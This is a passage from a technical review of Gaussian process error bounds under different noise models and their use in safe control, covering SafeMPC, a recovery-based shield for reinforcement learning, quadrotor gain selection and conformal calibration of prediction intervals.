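Capone and colleagues allow for a wrong length-scale but still assume independent Gaussian noise. Real measurement errors can have a hard limit, heavy tails or a shared bias, and a bound proved for one kind of noise may be invalid or needlessly wide for another. *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise* (Lahr, Köhler and colleagues, 2025) introduced a small simulated control problem that shows how much a bound's width matters. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Johannes Teutsch and colleagues, 2026) reused it.

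### A system with little room for error

The system has one state x and one control input u. Its next state is

x⁺ = 0.5x + u − 1 + f(x), where f(x) = exp(−x²) sin(10x)

The controller knows everything except f, which it estimates from noisy measurements. The next state must be at least 0.05x, and u must lie between −2.05 and 2.05. If η(x) is the half-width of the uniform error bound, the controller has to plan for f(x) = μ(x) − η(x). Even with the largest input, it can satisfy the constraint only if

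μ(x) − η(x) ≥ −1.05 − 0.45x

A controller that knew f would find a safe input at every state between −2 and 2. If it has only an interval for f, the room for error depends on the state. The lower end of the interval can lie up to 1.05 below the true value at x = 0, but only 0.13 below at x = −2 and 0.004 below near x = −0.16. Teutsch and colleagues score each bound by its success rate, the share of 1,000 test states in this range for which a safe input exists.

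A wide interval also increases the control effort where a safe input exists. The controller minimises the sum of the squared next state and the squared input, and at almost every state the safety constraint stops it from choosing a smaller input. So at those states, each extra 0.1 of half-width adds 0.1 to u.

### Four kinds of noise

Teutsch and colleagues prove a separate bound for each of four classes of noise. In all of them the noise ε has mean zero.

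| Class | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded | ε always lies between −m and m | Sensor readings after a filter has rejected outliers |
| Sub-Gaussian | The average of exp(sε) is at most exp(s²R²/2) for every number s | Thermal noise in a resistor |
| Sub-exponential | The same inequality, with ν in place of R, holds for s between −1/α and 1/α | Errors in wind power forecasts |
| Variance-bounded | The variance is at most R² | Log-normal variation in company sizes |

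Each class contains the ones listed before it, so a bound for variance-bounded noise is valid for all four, but it is much wider than a bound for sub-Gaussian noise. For 99.9 per cent probability at a single input, the factor on the noise part of the interval is 3.9 for sub-Gaussian noise and 31.6 for noise with only a variance limit. For a uniform bound built on a grid of 1,000 inputs, the factors are 5.5 and about 1,400. The variance-only factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points, whereas the sub-Gaussian factor depends on that number only through a logarithm.

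### Separating missing data from noise

The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the measurements, μ(x) = Σ hᵢyᵢ, with weights h = (K + λI)⁻¹k(x), where λ is the noise variance the GP assumes. Substituting yᵢ = f(xᵢ) + εᵢ splits the error in two:

f(x) − μ(x) = [f(x) − Σ hᵢ f(xᵢ)] − Σ hᵢεᵢ

The bracket is the error that would remain if the measurements had no noise. It equals the RKHS inner product of f with the function k(·, x) − Σ hᵢ k(·, xᵢ), so by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most B times the norm of that function. The squared norm is

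k(x, x) − 2hᵀk(x) + hᵀKh = σ²(x) − λ‖h‖²

This gives

|f(x) − μ(x)| ≤ B√(σ²(x) − λ‖h‖²) + |Σ hᵢεᵢ|

The first term measures how little the data constrain f at x, which Teutsch and colleagues attribute to a lack of exploration. The second term is the effect of noise. Far from the data, the exploration term rises to its prior value, while the weights fall to zero and so the noise term does too.

Older bounds do not reflect this difference. The bound in Abbasi-Yadkori's 2013 thesis and the 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues both limit the noise term by a multiple of σ(x), which is largest where noise has the least effect. In the one-observation example with ℓ = 1, B = 2 and noise of size 0.1, the 2021 theorem gave a half-width of 4.2 at x = 1, with 1.6 from exploration and 2.6 from noise. But the measurement has a weight of 0.60 in the prediction there, so if its error never exceeds 0.1,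 noise can move the prediction by at most 0.06.

### Three limits on the noise term

For a fixed x and fixed measurement locations, Σ hᵢεᵢ is a single random number. If the noise is independent and sub-Gaussian with size R, the sum is sub-Gaussian with size R‖h‖, and a standard inequality bounds it directly. Teutsch and colleagues extend this bound to all inputs with the kind of grid that Lederer and colleagues used for the robot arm. Unlike in that work, f is fixed and only the noise is random. In the one-observation example, on an interval of length 4, the half-width at x = 1 falls from 4.2 to 2.0.

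The 2021 bound without a log-determinant, also by Fiedler and colleagues, uses ‖h‖ too, but its factor grows with the square root of the number of measurements. The table compares the factors by which the two bounds multiply R‖h‖, for one input, a noise limit of 0.1 and δ = 0.001. Both bounds hold for every number of measurements at once.

| Measurements | Fiedler and colleagues | Teutsch and colleagues |
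|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 14.7 | 8.6 |
| 1,000 | 36.5 | 9.1 |

With ten measurements, the older bound has the smaller factor because the newer one must also account for its grid. As the number of measurements grows, the square root soon outweighs this advantage, and the newer bound has the smaller factor.

The simulations follow the same pattern. Teutsch and colleagues drew up to 1,000 random inputs in one, two and three dimensions, with B = 5 and three noise levels. With few data, the bound by Fiedler and colleagues gave an uncertainty region up to 7.5 per cent smaller than the new bound did, but its region soon became the larger of the two as data were added. The new bound was tighter than Abbasi-Yadkori's in all of these settings, and its advantage grew with the number of inputs. With a linear kernel, the two were about equally tight.

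The comparison probably overstates the new bound's advantage over Abbasi-Yadkori's. The formula printed for Abbasi-Yadkori's bound includes the log-determinant twice, while the 2021 theorem, which covers the same noise, includes it once. If the code follows the printed formula, the noise part of Abbasi-Yadkori's bound is up to 41 per cent too wide. Correcting this would not change the order of the bounds, though. For 1,000 evenly spread measurements in the one-input case, a rough calculation gives a half-width of 0.14 for the new bound, 0.57 for the one by Fiedler and colleagues, and 0.24 for Abbasi-Yadkori's with one log-determinant or 0.31 with two.

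When the noise has a hard limit but is usually much smaller, a variant of the new bound uses both facts. If the standard deviation is a fifth of the limit, as in these simulations, the variant reduces the noise part of the bound from about 0.13 to 0.08 at 1,000 measurements. It helped there only when there was one input and plenty of data.

On the control benchmark, Abbasi-Yadkori's bound had the lowest success rate. With little data, the bound by Fiedler and colleagues outperformed the new one by less than 1.1 per cent. After 1,000 measurements, the new bound allowed a safe input at more states than the other bounds did, and its cost was close to that of a controller given f.

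### Heavier tails

Teutsch and colleagues repeated the benchmark with chi-squared noise, a squared Gaussian variable shifted to have zero mean, which is sub-exponential but not sub-Gaussian. The sub-exponential bound reached a success rate of 71.6 per cent after 1,000 measurements. Neither the variance-only bound nor a 2019 bound by Chowdhury and Gopalan, which discards measurements above a cut-off, yielded any safe inputs. An improved version of the cut-off bound yielded some safe inputs at first, but none after 50 measurements.

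That is worse than using no data at all. The simulation assumes B = 1, which keeps f between −1 and 1, and this limit alone certifies a safe input at 53 per cent of the states. The cut-off methods also used a weaker limit than necessary, |f(x)| < 2, to set the cut-off. Using 1 instead would have roughly halved the noise part of their intervals, but the sub-exponential bound would still have been more than ten times narrower.

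### Bounds that hold with certainty

If the noise has a hard limit, an engineer can plan for the worst noise within it instead of using probabilities. *Error Bounds For Gaussian Process Regression Under Bounded Support Noise* (Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2025) uses the same split of the error. If the noise lies between −m and m, the noise term is at most m Σ|hᵢ|. The paper also shrinks the exploration term by replacing B with √(B² − c), where c is the smallest value of (y − ε)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹(y − ε) that the noise limit allows. Large measured values already account for part of the norm, which leaves less room for unexpected behavior elsewhere.

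The bound is valid for any λ, so the engineer can pick the one that gives the narrowest interval. For 20 measurements of x sin(x) with a noise limit of 0.5, Reed and colleagues got the best results when the GP's assumed noise standard deviation was between a tenth and a fifth of the limit.

They also prove a probabilistic version and offer a corollary meant to make it uniform by using the widest interval in a region at every input there. Teutsch and colleagues point out that this doesn't work, because each widened interval still holds with the stated probability at its own input, but the intervals may not all hold at once with that probability.

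Lahr and colleagues ask directly for the largest value that f(x) can take, given the data, the norm bound B and a limit E² on the noise energy, the sum of the squared errors. For any assumed noise standard deviation s, f(x) is at most

μₛ(x) + βₛσₛ(x), with βₛ² = B² + E²/s² − yᵀ(K + s²I)⁻¹y

where μₛ and σₛ are the GP's mean and standard deviation for that s. The smallest of these values over all s is exactly the largest f(x) that the assumptions permit, so no valid upper bound can be tighter. Every s gives a valid bound, which means that a controller short of time can stop the search early. The lower bound works the same way.

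The table applies four bounds to the one-observation example, with B = 2 and a measurement error of at most 0.1.

| Bound at x = 1 | Interval | Holds with |
|---|---|---|
| Fiedler and colleagues, 2021 theorem | −3.6 to 4.8 | 95% probability |
| Teutsch and colleagues | −1.4 to 2.6 | 95% probability |
| Reed and colleagues, worst case | −0.89 to 2.09 | Certainty |
| Lahr and colleagues, optimal | −0.87 to 2.00 | Certainty |

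Here the interval that holds with certainty is narrower than the one that holds with 95 per cent probability. The optimal interval is still 2.87 wide, though, and the controller in that example needed a width of at most 2. A better proof cannot narrow the optimal interval, so the engineer needs more data or a smaller B. With B = 1.5, the optimal interval would be 1.91 wide and a safe input would exist.

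With many measurements, the probabilistic bound becomes tighter than the worst-case bound. Suppose 100 sensor readings at neighbouring inputs all err by +0.1. Independent noise would almost never produce such errors, but a worst-case bound has to allow for them, so its interval cannot shrink much below the noise limit. Lahr and colleagues compared their worst-case bound with Abbasi-Yadkori's probabilistic bound on 1,000 random functions, with a noise limit of 0.01 and up to 1,000 measurements. Their bound was much tighter when data were scarce, but it then stopped improving, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking and became tighter. They warn that the shrinking interval may mislead if the noise is biased or correlated.

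An energy limit is also loose when the noise has a hard limit at each measurement. With 1,000 measurements and a limit of 0.01 on each, the total energy allows a single measurement to have an error of 0.32. A bound by Scharnhorst and colleagues keeps the separate limits and is tighter, but it requires fully solving a constrained optimisation problem whose number of variables grows with the data.

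### Wind that depends on direction

*Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise* (Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues, 2026) covers both kinds of noise limit, as well as functions with several outputs. Each limit is an ellipsoid, and the noise must lie inside all of them. The formula looks like the earlier one but has a separate assumed noise level for each ellipsoid. Any positive noise levels give a valid bound, and a point where the gradient is zero is always the global optimum. A controller can therefore adjust the levels while it optimises its plan.

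They simulated a quadrotor whose unknown acceleration in two directions depends on its tilt angle. Wind disturbs the measurements by up to 4.0 horizontally but only 0.5 vertically. Methods that accept only one limit had to assume 4.0 in every direction. The table shows the results for 1,000 measurements. A score of 0 means the bound is as tight as possible, and a score of 1 means it is no better than the norm limit without data.

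| Method | Wind limit | Average score | Average computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full optimisation | Ellipse | 0 | 303 s |
| 100 gradient steps on the new formula | Ellipse | 0.15 | 5.1 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | Single number | 0.19 | 2.7 s |
| Reed and colleagues | Single number | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

Reed and colleagues' formula is by far the fastest, but its intervals are much wider than necessary. With 100 measurements, its worst score was 2.09, so at some tilt angles the interval was wider than the limit from the norm alone. The tighter methods are too slow for a controller that replans every 20 milliseconds, unless it calculates the intervals in advance.

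### Inputs that depend on earlier noise

The theorem by Teutsch and colleagues treats the measurement locations as fixed in advance, which makes the weights hᵢ in the sum Σ hᵢεᵢ fixed too. But a controller uses noisy data to choose where the system goes next, so the noise affects later locations and therefore the weights.

A controller can bias its estimate by choosing when to stop measuring, even if each measurement is unbiased. Suppose each measurement of f(0) errs by +1 or −1 with equal probability. If the first reading is high, the controller accepts it. If it is low, the controller measures again and averages the two readings. The error in the estimate is then +1 with probability 1/2, 0 with probability 1/4, and −1 with probability 1/4, so it averages +0.25. If f measures safety, the controller will tend to overestimate it.

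The same dependence can arise without any such rule. When a GP learns a system's dynamics, the measurement of f at one state comes from observing the next state. A gust of wind during that step adds error to the measurement and also changes where the next measurement is taken.

Teutsch and colleagues mention the assumption in a footnote, yet they recommend their bound for safe Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each trial from earlier results, because the bound holds uniformly over time. Their simulations of interval size draw the inputs at random, so they do not test the bound on inputs chosen from earlier results. Abbasi-Yadkori's bound and the 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues do allow inputs that depend on past noise, which is part of the reason their intervals are wider. The bound by Reed and colleagues assumes a data set collected in advance. The worst-case bounds by Lahr and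 colleagues make no assumption about how the inputs were chosen, though the 2025 version requires them all to be different. According to their 2026 paper, worst-case bounds also suit controllers that keep only a subset of the data.

Teutsch and colleagues handle correlated noise by replacing R‖h‖ with √(hᵀCh). The engineer supplies the matrix C, which describes the size of the errors and how they vary together, or an upper limit on that matrix. For 100 measurements at one input with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the average has a standard deviation of 0.01 if the errors are independent and 0.033 if every pair has a correlation of 0.1. The weights must still be fixed, so this extension does not solve the problem of inputs chosen from noisy data.

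### The benchmark's norm is too small

All these bounds assume the kernel and B are known. The benchmark shows how easily B can be wrong, even for a function with a known formula.

Teutsch and colleagues use a squared-exponential kernel that corresponds to a length-scale of 0.05, with signal variance 1 and a norm bound of B = 1. The function f is 0.976 at x = 0.157 and −0.976 at x = −0.157. These inputs are more than six length-scales apart, so the two values are practically uncorrelated under the kernel, and any function through both has a norm of at least 1.38. The Fourier integral from the mass-spring-damper section gives a norm of 2.38 for the whole function. Changing the length-scale would not make the bound hold, because the norm of f is at least about 2.0 at any length-scale.

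Therefore, none of the theorems covers the intervals in this version of the benchmark. The intervals may still have contained f, since the noise terms are conservative, but the success rate does not measure this. It counts the states where the controller finds an input it classifies as safe, whether or not the input is safe, so a bound that is too narrow would increase the success rate.

The error matters most when there are few data, because the controller then depends most on its assumptions. With no measurements, the norm limit certified a safe input at 53 per cent of the states when B = 1, but at none when B = 2.38. After 1,000 measurements spread over the range, the exploration term is small, so the larger B would widen the interval only slightly. The ranking with plenty of data is therefore more reliable than the success rates early in learning.

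## Planning several steps ahead under guaranteed error sets

The controller in the noise benchmark plans only one step ahead. That is not enough for a machine with momentum, which can be within its limits but already moving too fast to stay there. The racing controllers plan 30 steps ahead by propagating variance, which gives no guarantee. Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues, in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration and Reinforcement Learning*, propagate sets instead. For each planned step, their algorithm, SafeMPC, computes a set that contains the true state, and it accepts a plan only if a trusted backup controller can take over at the end. Of the three main challenges that Scampicchio and colleagues name for MPC with GPs, SafeMPC addresses uncertainty propagation and closed-loop safety, but not scalability.

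### From one ellipsoid to the next

The next state is h(x, u) + g(x, u), where h is the nominal model and g is its unknown error. Koller and colleagues assume that the current state is known exactly and that no random disturbance acts on the system. They also assume that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the interval μ ± βσ contains g at every input the plans pass through, at all times. A uniform error bound is enough to guarantee this last assumption.

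Each set is an ellipsoid, made up of all x with (x − p)ᵀQ⁻¹(x − p) ≤ 1. Here p is the centre and the matrix Q determines the size and shape. The planner starts from the current state and computes each ellipsoid from the one before:

1. Linearise h around the centre p and the planned input u. A linear function turns an ellipsoid into another ellipsoid, now centred on h(p, u) + μ(p, u).
2. Bound everything the linear model leaves out. If l is the largest distance from p to a point in the ellipsoid, the remaining error in each state coordinate is at most βσ(p, u) + L_g l + cl²/2. L_g is the Lipschitz constant of g, and c limits how fast the slope of h can change.
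3. Enclose these errors in a second ellipsoid, add it to the first, and enclose the sum in a new ellipsoid.

The sets would soon become very large if the planned inputs were fixed numbers. Koller and colleagues therefore plan with feedback, u = k + K(x − p), which pushes the state back toward the set's centre, p. They choose K beforehand and optimise only k.

In one dimension, an ellipsoid is an interval with half-width r. The example system is x⁺ = x + u + g(x), with a constant posterior mean, σ = 0.05 at every planned point, β = 2 and L_g = 0.2. Each step gives r⁺ = 1.2r + 0.1 without feedback and r⁺ = 0.7r + 0.1 with feedback gain K = −0.5. The table compares these half-widths with two propagated standard deviations, and with the true deviation if g is 0.1 above the posterior mean everywhere.

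| Steps ahead | Set with feedback | Set without feedback | Two propagated standard deviations, no feedback | True deviation, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.50 |

In this example g is always within two standard deviations of the mean, but the propagated interval excludes the true state from the second step on because its calculation assumes independent errors. The guaranteed error sets account for the worst error at every step, including the case where the same error repeats.

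With feedback, the half-width never exceeds 0.33. But if L_g were 0.6 instead of 0.2, r would be multiplied by 1.1 at each step and the sets would grow without limit.

L_g is also hard to know, because g is unknown. A second version of the method linearises the posterior mean as well, which replaces L_g with βL_σ. Here L_σ bounds how fast σ can change. The engineer can calculate L_σ from the GP, but β now also affects how fast the sets grow. In the example with feedback and L_σ = 0.05, the multiplier is 0.6 for β = 2 and 1.0 for β = 10.

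### The backup controller

A finite plan doesn't cover what happens after its last step. Koller and colleagues therefore assume that the engineer already has a backup controller and a safe region from which that controller can keep the system within its limits forever. For a car, the backup controller could be a simple one that holds the car near the middle of its lane.

The last ellipsoid of every plan must lie entirely inside the safe region. SafeMPC applies the first input and then tries to compute a new plan. If it can't, it continues with the old plan and switches to the backup controller when that plan ends. So if the interval for g is correct, the system always has a safe way to continue, even if the optimiser fails.

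By the theorem, there is a probability of at least 1 − δ that the system respects all its limits at all times. A chance constraint like the one used in the race cars is much weaker, since a 1 per cent chance of violation at each step would allow an average of ten violations in 1,000 steps.

The need to return to the safe region limits how far ahead SafeMPC can plan. If that region runs from −0.5 to 0.5 in the example, a plan without feedback can have at most three steps, because the fourth interval does not fit inside it.

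A few steps are often enough to plan an emergency stop but too few to plan the task itself. Koller and colleagues therefore optimise a longer performance plan together with the safety plan and require both to begin with the same input. Safety does not depend on the performance plan, so that plan uses ordinary propagated variance.

They argue against the simpler approach of planning for performance and then applying the nearest safe input. Suppose the state is 0, negative states are unsafe, and the inputs are −1, 0 and 1. If the largest reward is at state −1 and a smaller one is at state 1, the planner chooses input −1. The nearest safe input is 0, so the system stays at 0 and never collects the reward at state 1.

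### The pendulum and cart-pole simulations

Koller and colleagues used β = 2 in their experiments, as in the quadrotor tests of SafeOpt, instead of the rigorous value from their paper. The simulated controllers therefore follow the theorem's method, but its probabilistic safety guarantee does not apply to them.

They also designed the backup controllers from the true equations of each system. On a real machine, the engineer would have to find a safe region without knowing g.

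In the first simulation, SafeMPC explored the dynamics of an inverted pendulum, starting from 25 measurements inside the safe region. The researchers compared safety plans of one to five steps. With one step, the algorithm could barely leave the safe region and soon stopped learning anything new. Four steps gave the best exploration. With five, the last ellipsoid was often too large to fit in the safe region, which made the algorithm too cautious.

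With the mass and length printed in the paper, gravity exerts a torque of at most 0.74 newton metres on the pendulum, and the motor can supply 1 newton metre. The motor could then lift the pendulum from any angle, so falling may have been less of a danger than Koller and colleagues suggest when they write that the pendulum falls beyond a certain angle.

The second task was to drive a cart to a target 0.4 metres from the end of its rail without letting its pole fall. Each of the six repetitions began with no data and ran for eight episodes of 50 steps. The baseline used only a performance plan, with chance constraints like those of Hewing and colleagues. SafeMPC added a two-step safety plan. Lower costs are better, and the baseline's costs include only its successful runs.

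| Steps in the performance plan | Baseline failures | SafeMPC failures | Baseline cost | SafeMPC cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 87.5% | 0% | 282 | Over 1,000 |
| 10 | 10.4% | 0% | 164 | 661 |
| 15 | 18.7% | 0% | 153 | 163 |

With 15 steps, ensuring safety reduced performance by only 7 per cent. Each percentage is calculated from 48 runs, so even if none failed, the true failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

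The comparison doesn't show how much the ellipsoids contributed, because the baseline lacked both the ellipsoids and a backup controller. Koller and colleagues attribute the baseline's failures with 15 steps to the optimiser finding no plan when there was no backup controller to use. A baseline with propagated variance and the same backup controller would have separated the two effects.

### What a faster GP adds to the interval

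Computing the posterior variance takes most of SafeMPC's computing time, so Koller and colleagues kept at most 150 measurements. The computation needed for exact training grows with the cube of the number of measurements.

The race cars used inducing inputs to save time. But an approximate GP has a different mean and standard deviation from the full GP, so a bound proved for the full GP does not apply to it. The 2021 theorem by Fiedler and colleagues still holds if the GP discards some of its data. In *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features*, Jagdt, Menn and colleagues (2026) found no existing uniform error bound for methods that summarise all the data.

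Jagdt and colleagues prove an error bound for a GP built from sine and cosine waves. A stationary kernel is a weighted sum of waves of all frequencies, but they keep only the frequencies with the largest weights on a fixed, evenly spaced grid. The GP then becomes a linear regression with M unknown weights, where M is one more than twice the number of frequencies kept.

| Operation | Full GP | Wave-based GP |
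|---|---|---|
| Evaluating the marginal likelihood | N³ | M³ |
| Adding a measurement | N² | M² |
| Predicting the mean at one input | N | M |

A model with only M unknown weights can easily become overconfident. Once the data have determined the weights, its standard deviation is close to zero everywhere, even if g contains frequencies that the model leaves out. The interval has to make up for this. Let Pg be the part of g that the chosen waves can represent, and ε the largest value of |g(z) − Pg(z)|. The theorem implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every input z satisfies

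|g(z) − μ(z)| ≤ ε + (β + √N ε/σₙ) σ(z)

where β has the same form as for a full GP, with an RKHS norm bound B and a log-determinant, and σₙ is the GP's noise standard deviation. The missing waves therefore enter twice. They are missing from the prediction itself, and they also distort the measurements used to fit the other weights.

In one dimension, ε shrinks quickly as frequencies are added. For a squared-exponential kernel with length-scale 0.5, signal variance 0.5, a grid period of 15 and B = 1, the paper's formula bounds ε by 0.24 with 10 frequencies, 0.006 with 20 and 0.00002 with 30. With three inputs, covering the same range as the 20 frequencies would take about 17,000 frequencies, which means about 34,000 features. The method is therefore best for smooth functions of a few inputs.

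Jagdt and colleagues limit ε to 1 per cent of the noise standard deviation. With 400 measurements, the missing waves then add at most 0.2 to the scaling factor, which is already above 20 because B is 20. With a million measurements they could add up to 10, so a growing data set eventually needs more frequencies.

The researchers tested the method inside SafeMPC on a simulated pendulum, this time with a calculated β. They used δ = 0.05 for each of the two state coordinates, so the guaranteed probability of safety is 90 per cent. The test was mild because the nominal mass was less than 1 per cent too low, the motor was again stronger than gravity, and B was estimated from noise-free samples of g, which would not be available on a real machine.

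- **Safety:** with either GP, the trajectories stayed within the limits and the plans returned to the safe region.
- **Exploration:** both GPs gathered similar amounts of information, averaged over 50 runs, for every size of initial data set.
- **Speed:** the time per step hardly depended on the amount of data with the wave-based GP, but grew with the full GP. The new method was faster only on the larger data sets, and its speed varied more between runs because the fitted length-scales determine how many frequencies it needs.

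### A shield for a learning agent

A shield checks each action a reinforcement learning agent proposes and replaces it if it looks unsafe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) presents a shield built from a GP and a linear backup controller. The shield predicts one step with the proposed action and up to N further steps under the backup controller. It allows the action only if every predicted ellipsoid is within the limits and the last one is inside a region that the backup controller never leaves.

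Goodall and Belardinelli's method resembles SafeMPC, but it builds its ellipsoids from propagated variance, whereas SafeMPC derives its multi-step sets from the error bound at single inputs. They approximate each prediction as Gaussian by matching its mean and covariance, and scale the ellipsoid to a chosen failure probability per step. Their theorem assumes that the GP is well calibrated along the whole predicted path and that the true distribution is close enough to a Gaussian. Their experiments used inducing inputs, so even a proved bound for the full GP would not have guaranteed this calibration.

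The ellipsoids are also smaller than the stated probability requires. Their radius comes from the formula for a single Gaussian variable, which gives 3.72 standard deviations for a failure probability of 0.01 per cent. In four dimensions, an ellipsoid of that radius leaves out about 0.8 per cent of a Gaussian's probability. The chance of violating any one linear constraint at one step is at most 0.01 per cent, but each check covers several constraints and many steps, so the overall chance of a violation can be higher.

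The table shows the average reward in four of the ten simulated tasks and, in brackets, the probability of a safe run at the end of training. DMPS is an earlier shield that uses the exact dynamics and ran without noise. CPO and PPO-Lag are learning methods that limit violations only on average.

| Task | New shield | DMPS | CPO | PPO-Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole at a target speed | 30.7 (1.000) | 65.1 (1.000) | 152.0 (0.980) | 171.0 (0.811) |
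| Mountain car | 91.3 (1.000) | 81.2 (1.000) | −30.4 (0.995) | 73.2 (0.884) |
| Avoiding an obstacle, harder version | 22.9 (1.000) | 20.2 (1.000) | 15.3 (0.939) | 34.2 (0.000) |
| Hopper, a one-legged robot | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,000 (1.000) | 1,005 (0.976) | 624 (0.000) |

The new shield was perfectly safe at the end of training in all ten tasks. For the cart-pole, the theorem guarantees only a 0.98 probability of safety. The caption of the results table gives a failure probability of 0.00001 per step, but the guaranteed values match 0.0001, which adds up to 0.02 over 200 steps.

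Early in training, the agent violated the limits because the GP was not yet accurate. According to the full version of the paper, training starts from a data set of random experience. Koller and colleagues, by contrast, collected the first data for their pendulum under the backup controller.

In the Hopper task, the shield intervened at every step, so the learned policy never acted and the score of 1,000 came from the backup controller. Goodall and Belardinelli conclude that practical performance depends critically on the backup controller and on the size of the safe region the engineer can verify.

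### Lower gains for a quadrotor

A GP error bound can also help an engineer choose feedback gains. High gains reduce tracking errors but make a quadrotor react abruptly. In *Aggressiveness-Aware Learning-based Control of Quadrotor UAVs with Safety Guarantees*, Colombo, Beckers and Giribet (2026) use a GP to predict unknown forces and torques, so the feedback has less to correct. They prove that if the uniform error bound is small enough relative to the gains, the tracking error eventually stays below a chosen limit with the stated probability.

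The proof has a gap because it assumes that the disturbance left after compensation is at most a multiple of the GP's error. The GP predicts six disturbances, but a quadrotor has only four inputs, its total thrust and three torques, so it cannot directly cancel a sideways force even if the GP predicts it exactly. The theorem therefore does not cover the sideways wind in the paper's own simulations.

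The simulations don't use the theorem's error bound either. Colombo and colleagues ran the controller with a range of gains and picked the lowest that brought the position error below 0.1 metres at the end of a 20-second flight. The GP's standard deviation served only to reduce the correction when the GP was uncertain. These are the results under the strongest disturbance, with the typical rate of change of the torque during the first three seconds:

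| Controller | Final position error | Torque change per second |
|---|---|---|
| Low gains | 0.351 m | 5.7 N m |
| High gains | 0.190 m | 8.2 N m |
| Highest gains tested | 0.134 m | 10.9 N m |
| Low gains and GP | 0.028 m | 6.1 N m |

No gain in the tested range met the 0.1-metre limit without the GP, but even the lowest gains met it once the GP was added. The torque then changed only slightly faster than with low gains alone. Updating the GP during the flight with 350 more points reduced the final error to 0.025 metres.

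The GP had an advantage that it would not have on a real quadrotor. Its 20 input features included the strength of the disturbance, and its 1,162 training points came from simulations at the same two strengths that Colombo and colleagues used in the tests. The result is good evidence that an accurate prediction can replace high gains, but it does not test whether the GP's uncertainty estimates are correct.

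Like the studies of SafeMPC, the wave-based GP and the shield, the study by Colombo and colleagues ran only in simulation. They leave hardware flights to future work, in which they also plan to calibrate the uncertainty bounds from flight data.

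## Conformal calibration of Gaussian process intervals

So far, β has come from assumptions about the unknown function or from convention. Conformal calibration sets it using the GP's errors on data held out from training. This doesn't require an RKHS norm, a Lipschitz constant or a correct kernel, but the guarantee holds only on average over measurements, not for every state a controller might visit.

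### A scaling factor from held-out errors

In split conformal prediction, the engineer fits the GP and its hyperparameters to one part of the data and then leaves them fixed. Each of the n held-out measurements gets a score, its error in standard deviations:

sᵢ = |yᵢ − μ(xᵢ)| / σ(xᵢ)

For a target failure rate α, the scaling factor β is the k-th smallest of the n scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. The interval for the next measurement is μ(x) ± βσ(x). σ² includes the noise variance, although the guarantee holds for any positive σ(x).

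The proof assumes that the held-out measurements and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable.

1. The GP does not depend on the held-out data or the new measurement, so their n + 1 scores are exchangeable too.
2. The new score is therefore equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The new measurement lies inside the interval if its rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1), and this is at least 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage.

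A badly chosen kernel produces large scores and so a wide interval, but the coverage still holds. In the one-observation example with ℓ = 3, the GP predicts 0.94 at x = 1, while the true value is −0.5. If 99 held-out measurements all lie at x = 1, their errors are about 4.1 standard deviations, and the 90th smallest score is about 4.4. The 90 per cent interval runs from −0.6 to 2.5 and contains the true value, which the usual two-standard-deviation interval missed. An engineer with 99 measurements at one input would do better to train on them. Calibration is more useful when the held-out points are spread over many inputs.

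### How many points a small failure rate needs

With 99 held-out points and α = 0.1, k is 90. A failure rate of 0.001 requires at least 999 points, and with exactly 999, β is the largest score. With fewer points, k exceeds n, and only an infinitely wide interval is guaranteed to meet that rate. If a 100-step plan may fail with a total probability of 0.01, a union bound allows each step a failure probability of 0.0001, which requires at least 9,999 points.

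These numbers are minimums, and the stated rate is an average over possible held-out sets. With 999 independent points and the largest score as β, the actual failure rate is above 0.002 for about 14 per cent of held-out sets. To be 95 per cent sure that the failure rate is at most 0.001, the engineer needs 2,995 points.

A race car that records data every 20 milliseconds collects 9,999 points in 200 seconds, but these points are not exchangeable with those of a future lap. A random split makes this worse because each held-out point then lies between training points recorded just before and after it. Holding out whole laps and scoring each by its largest error is safer. The miniature-car experiment would then give only 20 scores, too few to guarantee a failure rate below 1 in 21.

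Scoring whole trajectories also avoids the union bound. With one score per trajectory, 99 trajectories are enough for a total failure probability of 0.01, however long the plan is. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) similarly calibrates a bound on the gap between nominal and true trajectories and tightens the planner's constraints by that bound.

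Ma, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Reachability for Safe Control in Unknown Environments*, compared whole-trajectory scores with the union bound for a neural-network model of the dynamics. They calibrated the error of the predicted states on 1,000 trajectories with α = 0.1. The two approaches gave nearly the same results in most of their simulations, but the union bound was better for a two-dimensional quadrotor. For a cart-pole, their controller had a high guaranteed probability of safety over at least 50 steps, while no rival had a useful guarantee beyond 20. The guaranteed probability cannot exceed 83 per cent, even if all 2,000 test trajectories pass the check, because the formula also allows for sampling error in the starting states.

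### Calibrating without holding data back

Holding out data for calibration is expensive when each measurement requires a flight or a trial. An engineer who holds out 15 of 30 measurements can't get a 95 per cent interval, which requires at least 19 held-out measurements. *Guaranteed Coverage Prediction Intervals with Gaussian Process Regression* (Papadopoulos, 2023) uses full conformal prediction, in which every measurement is used for both training and calibration.

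The method tests each possible value ỹ of the new measurement. It adds the pair (x, ỹ) to the data, computes a score for all n + 1 points, and keeps ỹ unless the new point's score is among the largest. The kept values form the interval. The method must treat the new point exactly like the others. Otherwise the training errors tend to be smaller than the new error, and the interval is much too narrow.

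Trying infinitely many values sounds impossible, but GPs have a shortcut. The error at point i when the GP is trained on all the other points is

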